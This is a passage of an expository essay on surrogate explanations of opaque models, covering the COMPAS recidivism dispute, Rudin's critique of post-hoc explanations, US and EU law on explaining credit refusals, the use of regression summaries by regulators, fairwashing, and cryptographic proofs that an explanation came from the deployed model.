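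In the Broward data, they form a curve for both the violence score and the general score. Rudin and colleagues approximated the general score's curve with three line segments. The raw score, which COMPAS later converts to a 1-to-10 scale, falls by 0.056 points a year until about age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white defendants, so a model that does not fully account for age can wrongly attribute some of its effect to race. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica used a linear term for age. The published regression instead divides age into three bands, but the objection still applies. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the general score falls by about 0.82 points between the ages of 25 and 45, and the regression ignores age differences within that range.

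Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and used four methods to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the most accurate method had a typical error of 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. Across both scores and all four methods, adding race reduced the error by at most about 3%. They therefore hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

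However, a small gain in accuracy can correspond to a larger gap between groups. Suppose the whole improvement from 0.520 to 0.506 came from a constant difference g between two groups of equal size that were otherwise alike. Then g²/4 = 0.520² − 0.506², so g is about 0.24 points. For defendants under 33, a four-year difference in age changes the score by about the same amount. Nearly equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS treats the groups alike, though the calculation does not show that it treats them differently. The models without race are also surrogates, so even if they are accurate, they cannot establish which inputs COMPAS uses, and neither can ProPublica's regression.

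Both analyses also lacked inputs that could settle the question. COMPAS uses 12 questionnaire items on work and education and 10 on substance abuse, none of which Rudin and colleagues had. One item asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. If black and white defendants tend to answer it differently, a model fitted without those answers may attribute their effect to race.

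Part of the disagreement is about what "depends on race" means. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the reporters were looking for a relationship between race and scores. That relationship exists if black defendants get higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record because of their answers about work. COMPAS would still not be using race as an input, and its developer could defend or attack the question about work on its merits. A regression without the work answers cannot distinguish this situation from one in which the reporters modelled age badly.

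Rudin and colleagues also criticize the comparison of error rates because it does not control for age or criminal history. They show that a simple model based only on age is as unfair as COMPAS by that measure. Their argument is about how to define fairness and does not change the counts.

### The developer's reply

Northpointe's representatives, Jackson and Mendoza, replied to the paper in 2020. They said it had wrongly treated an informal description in the practitioner's guide as a complete technical account of the violence score, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and point out that the description is an equation. They suggest that the true formula may first apply some nonlinear transformation to age, as their data had indicated.

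The published equation was therefore a simplified explanation of the deployed score, issued by the people who knew the real formula. Agencies had the equation in their manuals, and three researchers who study such models assumed it was exact. The researchers discovered the mismatch only because they had thousands of actual scores to compare with the equation's results.

Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that when Rudin and colleagues removed age from their models, they kept age at first arrest, which is closely related. The researchers had also counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they reran part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the general score. Their earlier finding that the score hardly depended on criminal history may therefore have come partly from using the wrong input.

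The number of inputs was also disputed. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant objects to a 2018 article that described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, saying that most of these questions assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 inputs. A 2026 study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, describes COMPAS as combining information from 137 questions to produce its risk classifications, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that every score uses all of them.

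Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues answer that the person being scored does not have this access. They also welcome a sign that the company behind COMPAS was trying to make the model public under a patent.

Outsiders analyzing the Broward data did not have access to the weights or know how the formula transforms age and combines questionnaire answers into the intermediate totals. They could not determine how much the answers about work and drug use contribute, whether these explain the racial difference that remained, or whether some surprising scores were mistakes. One defendant whose record included cocaine trafficking and a violent felony received a score of 1, the lowest possible. Rudin and colleagues suspect wrong or missing data because, as they understand the formula, nothing could offset such a record,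 but they could not check.

### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin (2018) argues more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the model is inaccurate for some inputs. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that because users cannot know whether a given explanation is correct, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

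The first part of the argument fits the earlier cases well. Engineers installed the gear-shifting table when they could turn a decision tree into an identical one, and researchers no longer needed a network once they had compressed the collision-avoidance tables exactly.

The conclusion about trust is too broad, because some claims hold even if the surrogate makes errors. Suppose a surrogate labels 12% of defendants high risk and agrees with the network on 90% of defendants. The network must then label between 2% and 22% high risk. A jail with room for a quarter of all defendants therefore has enough space for everyone the network labels high risk, whichever defendants the two models disagree on. A claim about a small group of defendants is less secure, as with the warehouse robot's close-range states. Even 100% agreement would not show that the network ignores poverty.

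The operator can also catch many of the errors by running the surrogate on each case the network decides and withholding the explanation if the outputs differ. With 90% agreement, one defendant in ten would get no explanation, which may be unacceptable where the law requires reasons. The others would get an explanation that matches the network's output but might still give the wrong reasons for it.

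Rudin considers this second problem more important. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history and do not take race as an input. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could predict the models' outputs fairly well with a rule such as "high risk because the person is black". That rule would be a false account of how the model works, and Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake. She suggests that criminologists had already identified it, and cites *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. She proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. As a summary, ProPublica's regression could still be evidence of a pattern in the scores, if it modelled age well enough.

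People who use approximate explanations can reply that complex models typically perform better than readable ones, so it is often desirable to use a complex model and explain it. Lakkaraju and Bastani make this point, although they also warn about misleading explanations. An explanation of the whole model can then help people validate it before deployment. Rudin disputes that complex models perform better when the inputs have a clear meaning. For recidivism, she reports that a short list of rules is as accurate as COMPAS. One such list, which Rudin and colleagues give as an illustration, predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

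If a list like that performs as well as the secret score, a court gains no accuracy by using the score. But readable models don't perform as well on every task. The gear-shifting tree, for example, lost most of its network's gain in fuel economy. Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box, but her examples come from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance, not closed-loop control.

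Another defense is that a surrogate can be useful just for suggesting tests, as it was for Jacobs and colleagues with intrusion detectors and for Lopez-Miguel and colleagues with controllers in 2026. A mistake in the surrogate might then waste a test but could not create a false accusation. Rudin's objection that people must troubleshoot two models instead of one still partly applies, since the VPN tree identified the wrong bytes.

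A reviewer can also use many surrogates at once. Fisher and colleagues, cited by Rudin and colleagues, consider all models of a given type that approximate COMPAS well and look for those that depend on race the most and the least. In the invented court, this method would find one model that relies entirely on poverty and another that ignores it. The reviewer would see that the records are not enough to answer the question. The range is informative about the deployed model only if that model, or one much like it, is among those considered.

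### What reviewers notice

In a small study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, law students who saw a high-fidelity rule set were far more willing to approve a bail model than those who saw its actual rules. Careful reading offers little protection when an explanation uses different inputs from the model, as in the hypothetical court, where the surrogate contains no error for a reader to find.

More detail can also make an explanation harder to use. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that people have more trouble predicting a model's output from a longer explanation. A long rule set shows a reviewer more of what the model does than a short one, but the reviewer may misread even the rules that are correct.

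People also overlook errors in a score's input data. Rudin estimates that if clerks mistype 1% of answers and COMPAS needs more than 130, over half of questionnaires will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the figure for 130 answers is 73%. But if the violence score uses only 26 of those answers, the chance that at least one of the 26 is wrong is 23%. Someone checking a completed form would need to know which answers the score uses, which the form does not show.

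Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose COMPAS score was wrong because of a data error, noticed the mistake only after he was denied parole. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. He needed to know how the score would change if one input changed. A surrogate could have suggested an answer, but even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can get that kind of question wrong. Someone with access to COMPAS could have found the answer by correcting the entry and recalculating the score.

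## Credit decisions and explanations owed to applicants and regulators

People who are refused credit have a legal right to an explanation in both the United States and the European Union. The lender keeps using its model and seldom discloses it, so the applicant learns about it from a few sentences and a regulator may see only a summary. Applicants need a correct account of one decision, while regulators need to know how the model treats many people and whether it harms a particular group, so an explanation can meet one need without meeting the other.

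### How lenders derive reasons for a refusal

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor. Regulation B, the US rule on refusal notices, lets lenders choose how to pick the main reasons for a refusal, and its official commentary accepts two methods. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who barely passed. The other is to compare the applicant with everyone who applied. In this invented example, the passing score is 105 and the applicant has 65 points.

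| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 35 | 15 | 48 | 28 |
| Card balances | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 15 |

The main reason is card balances by one method and missed payments by the other. Both methods use the real scorecard without approximation, so even a fully readable model can yield more than one defensible main reason.

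A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Many explanation tools use a rule called the Shapley value to divide a change in the network's output among the inputs. Suppose a network gives a typical applicant a 90% chance of repaying. Replacing only the typical missed payments with those of the applicant being scored lowers the chance to 80%, replacing only the card balances lowers it to 85%, and replacing both lowers it to 55%. Missed payments lower the chance by 10 points if they change first and 30 if they change second, an average of 20. Card balances lower it by 5 or 25 points, an average of 15. The two averages add up to the whole drop of 35 points. Choosing a different typical applicant would change these figures.

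A lender can also fit a decision tree to the network and read the reason for a decision from the branch the applicant follows. As in the example of the invented court, the tree may reach the same decision as the network using different inputs.

The lender can run the network to check whether the tree gives the network's actual reason for a refusal. If the tree attributes a refusal to high card balances, the lender lowers the balances in the applicant's file and runs the network again. If the network still refuses, but approves once the missed payments are removed, the notice should cite the missed payments. The lender also has to test combinations, because when either problem alone is enough for a refusal, removing only one doesn't change the decision.

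### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to request them. A low score alone is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary, as quoted by CDIA, a trade association for consumer-data companies, requires lenders to "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if it is unclear to the applicant how those reasons relate to creditworthiness.

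The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau advised that the notice requirements apply equally to black-box models that lenders may not understand well enough to comply, according to the law firm Venable (2023). In a footnote, the bureau said that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must still be able to validate the approximation.

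The second, the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. A lender may use the checklist only if the reasons it ticks are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal. In a statement on the circular, the CFPB warned that lenders may refuse applicants for reasons that the applicants would not think relevant to their finances and that a standard checklist may not include.

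The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave three reasons: it now issues guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody is entitled to rely on non-binding guidance. The bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed both circulars in June 2026.

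The duty comes from the act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of the 67 documents it withdrew. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, though the bureau is less likely to pursue those that give poor ones.

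An approximate surrogate can help a lender meet this duty but does not meet it alone. Regulation B does not forbid surrogates, and the commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two methods above. But each notice must give the actual reasons for that applicant's refusal. A lender that sends an applicant the wrong reason cannot defend the error by showing that the surrogate agrees with the network on 98% of other applicants. The lender therefore needs to check each reason against the network.

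### What the EU court held

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

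The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This explanation was vague. It also failed to account for the refusal, because her score was good, as the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had breached the GDPR, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had already told her enough, so CK went back to court.

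The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to give CK at least the following:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK. She could then check whether the explanation was consistent with how the agency had scored other people.

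The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Earlier guidelines did not require companies to disclose a full algorithm, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The CJEU went further and held that a complex formula alone is not enough, because it is not an intelligible explanation. A company could instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

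Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain a credit decision. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the Swiss banking law center CDBF, explains that a company can submit protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The ruling does not mention surrogates, but its reasoning suggests that a surrogate could leave out detail as long as it still described the procedure the model follows. Some omission is acceptable because an explanation has to be simpler than the model. A surrogate that uses criminal history where the network uses poverty would fail this test, even with 100% fidelity.

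A network with hundreds of interacting inputs may have no short description that is also true. It is easier to state correctly how a specific change to the inputs would have affected the decision. For example, a lender can check the statement "With no missed payments, and everything else the same, you would have passed" by running the deployed model with that change. A surrogate can suggest which change to try. However, a statement about one change describes only part of the decision procedure, so it may not satisfy the duty to explain by itself.

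### A regulator who sees only a summary

A regulator could avoid these difficulties by requiring every lender to use a model simple enough to read, but *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that this often does more harm than good. The paper gives the main defense of letting a lender deploy a complex model while a regulator reviews a simplified account of it.

In their theory, a lender wants a score that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also has another goal, such as similar scores for different ethnic groups or caution about a recession. The regulator cannot take in the whole score and sees only a linear regression of it on a few chosen variables. It can dictate the coefficients of that regression. The lender then picks the score it likes best among those that produce the required coefficients. Blattner and colleagues prove that the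 result has two parts:

score = the part the regulator dictates + whatever the lender would have added anyway.

The regulator dictates the part of the score that is a weighted sum of the chosen variables. The regulator has no control over the rest, which is the part of the lender's preferred score that no weighted sum of those variables can reproduce.

Write L(x) for the lender's ideal score, R(x) for the regulator's, and s(x) for any weighted sum of the chosen variables, including a constant. When the two sides want different scores for the same population, the regulator does better with a complex model and a summary than with a simple model if

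smallest average of [L(x) − R(x) − s(x)]² < smallest average of [R(x) − s(x)]².

Requiring a simple model makes sense only if the regulator would lose more from the part of its disagreement with the lender that it cannot correct through the summary than from simplifying its own ideal score. This means the disagreement must be harder to describe than the ideal score. If the regulator and the lender merely care about different groups of borrowers and would score each borrower alike, a flexible model suits both, given enough data, and requiring a simple one only does harm.

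The choice of variables matters just as much. Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a regulator worried about a recession and a score based on whether the applicant has defaulted before and whether the applicant has a home-equity credit line. In a version with illustrative numbers, half of all applicants have a past default, 30% have a credit line, and the two are independent. A past default lowers the ideal score by 20 points for both the lender and the regulator. A credit line raises the lender's ideal score by 10 points because it is a good sign in normal times, but lowers the regulator's by 10 because it is a bad sign in a recession.

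| Policy | Share of variation in the lender's ideal score that the summary captures | Average squared distance from the regulator's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, summary in terms of past default | 83% | 84 |
| Complex model, summary in terms of the credit line | 17% | 0 |
| Simple model using past default only | No summary needed | 21 |

The higher-fidelity summary is useless to this regulator because it covers past defaults, which both sides already agree about. Relying on it is even worse than requiring a simple model. The other summary captures only 17% of the variation, but it lets the regulator correct the whole disagreement. Blattner and colleagues call a summary chosen to capture as much of the score as possible "agnostic", and one chosen to capture the disagreement "targeted". They prove that the targeted summary is the better choice whenever the two sides want different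 scores for the same population. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between ethnic groups, the best variables to include are those that predict group membership, not repayment.

This arrangement also avoids part of the usual problem with surrogates, which is that a claim about the surrogate may not hold for the deployed network. The regulator approves the claim that regressing the deployed score on these variables over this population gives these coefficients. This is a fact about the deployed score, however poorly the regression fits it.

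### Results from lending data

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to predict from 518 variables whether each person would repay over the next two years. Their summaries and simple models each used five variables. They estimated ethnicity from names and addresses, did not use it to compute the scores, and measured the results on files they had set aside.

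In the table, a positive gap favors the majority group. An applicant is approved if the predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Gap in average score, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, lender's free choice | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
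| Complex, regulator's ideal | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |

With a targeted summary, the approval gap almost disappears, and the score still predicts repayment better than either simple model. The agnostic summary relies on records of past credit trouble, such as the share of accounts ever overdue. The targeted one includes signs of access to credit, such as the average card limit, which differ more between the groups.

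The advantage of targeting looks smaller in the average scores, where the gap falls only from 4.56 to 3.98 points. The regulator's simple model reduces it slightly more, to 3.48. The near-zero approval gap therefore depends partly on the 85% cutoff, and a lender that also used the score to set interest rates might still treat the groups differently.

The simple models were limited to five variables. A linear model using all 518 had an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934, so most of the accuracy lost by the simple models came from that limit.

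In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. Blattner and colleagues took 50,000 people whose card applications had been rejected and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. The lender gave bad times a weight of 20%. The error in bad times was 0.1778 when the lender chose freely, 0.1564 with an agnostic summary, 0.1555 with a targeted one, and 0.1752 with the regulator's simple model. Both summaries reduced the error much more than the simple model did, but targeting added little because the same variables predicted default and sensitivity to a recession.

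Blattner and colleagues conclude that both the lender and the regulator prefer complex models with summaries to simple models. The published errors support this when the regulator imposes the simple model. Under the lender's weighting, the error is 0.142 with that model and 0.131 with a complex model and the targeted summary. But the error is 0.123 when the lender chooses its own simple model, so in this case the lender would prefer that to a complex model with the targeted summary.

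### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations of complex models cannot achieve what transparency laws intend when the parties' interests conflict, and that other mechanisms would often work better. It points out that people usually demand explanations in exactly these situations. A refused applicant, for example, wants grounds to challenge a decision that the lender wants to stand. The explanations are also ambiguous, because they depend on the method, its settings and the data used for comparison, and often no fact settles which version is right. The lender can therefore choose the version that suits it without stating anything false.

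Even with the simple scorecard at the start of this section, a lender can influence which reason an applicant is given. If card balances sound more acceptable than missed payments, the lender can make them the stated reason by comparing the applicant with people who barely passed. A surrogate gives the lender more choice. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that rule lists with high fidelity to an unfair model can look considerably fairer than the model itself.

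Part of this criticism does not apply to Blattner and colleagues, because their regulator chooses the variables and sets the coefficients. A lender that must produce a particular regression cannot substitute one that makes it look better. But they assume that the lender only wants accurate predictions. A lender that wanted to exclude a minority group could do so in the part of the score that the regulator does not control, using whatever information about group membership the five variables miss. The regulator would not notice, because the coefficients would still be the required ones.

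Their regulator also needs a lot of access, because someone has to run the deployed score on a representative set of files to check the coefficients. If the regulator can do that and has an estimate of each person's ethnicity, it can measure the gap between groups directly and set a limit on it. Under the paper's formulas, a lender that minimized its error under the right limit on the score gap would choose the regulator's ideal score, which no summary achieved in the data. A direct test is therefore at least as good as a targeted summary for a harm the regulator can measure. This supports Bordt and colleagues' preference for other mechanisms. A summary is more useful if the regulator can identify variables linked to the harm but cannot measure the harm for each borrower.

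### A surrogate fitted to random inputs

An outside reviewer may have access to the model but not to the customers' confidential files. The reviewer can then only make up inputs, run the model on them, and fit a tree to the results. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong with a network that predicts whether credit card customers will default. The tree fitted to that network contained the rule that a customer who paid more than 373,000 last month will not default, whatever their payment history.

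Such a rule can arise if, for example, the largest payment on record is 900,000 and the reviewer spreads the made-up payments evenly between zero and that amount. About 59% of the made-up customers have then paid more than 373,000, so even a crude rule about them adds a lot to the tree's fidelity. But if real customers pay 6,000 on average, at most 1.6% of them can have paid more than 373,000, because a larger share would push the average above 6,000. More than half of the reviewer's evidence would then concern a group that includes at most 1.6% of real customers.

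The tree may be wrong about the few customers who make a large payment. If a customer misses payments for months and then pays off a large sum, the tree predicts "no default", but the missed payments may still affect the network's prediction. A reviewer relying on the tree might report that customers can erase a bad record with one large payment, or fail to notice how much the network relies on payment history for everyone else.

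The tree had low fidelity to the network on the real customers. Marton and colleagues could see this because they had the data, but they warn that a reviewer without it could not measure fidelity and might never notice the mistake. Testing the tree on new made-up customers would not reveal the mistake either, because they would come from the same unrealistic distribution.

Marton and colleagues propose a second neural network that takes the first one's weights as input and outputs a decision tree. They train it on many networks that were themselves trained on artificial tasks, so it needs no customer data when applied to the lender's network. In the default example, its tree made more sensible splits and matched the network much better on real customers. A reviewer without those customers' files still could not confirm the match. It would be simpler for the lender, or an authority with access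 to the files, to run the reviewer's tree on real customers and report how often it agrees with the network.

### Proof of origin and proof of faithfulness

Even a reviewer who trusts the explanation method has to trust that the lender applied it to the right model. A lender could use one network to refuse applicants and another to produce the explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret data it used.

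The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that matches only the network's current weights and doesn't disclose them. For each applicant, the lender provides a decision, an explanation and a proof that the explanation came from the committed network by an agreed method. The applicant or regulator can verify the proof without seeing the weights. The explanation method is a version of LIME, which generates inputs close to the applicant's, runs the network on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

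A valid proof shows that the explanation came from the network the lender committed to. If the proof also covers the decision and everyone checks against the same commitment, the lender cannot invent the explanation, take it from a fairer network, or secretly use different networks for different applicants. Such a proof would have helped in CK's dispute, where the agency wanted to protect its formula and the expert wanted a way to verify the explanation, but it would not have proved that CK's personal data were correct.

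A valid proof also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the network. LIME's linear model is a surrogate for the network near one applicant, and it can fit badly if the network's behavior changes sharply there. If the agreed method involved fitting a tree to random inputs, the lender could supply a valid proof for the rule about payments above 373,000. The proof would confirm that the tree came from the right network by the right steps, but the tree would still be wrong about real customers.

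The lender could also prove a fidelity score by including the comparison of the two models in the computation. The regulator would have to choose the inputs, since a lender that chose them could pick ones on which the models agree. The proof would guarantee that the lender calculated the score correctly, but the score would support no stronger claims than any other fidelity score measured on the same inputs.
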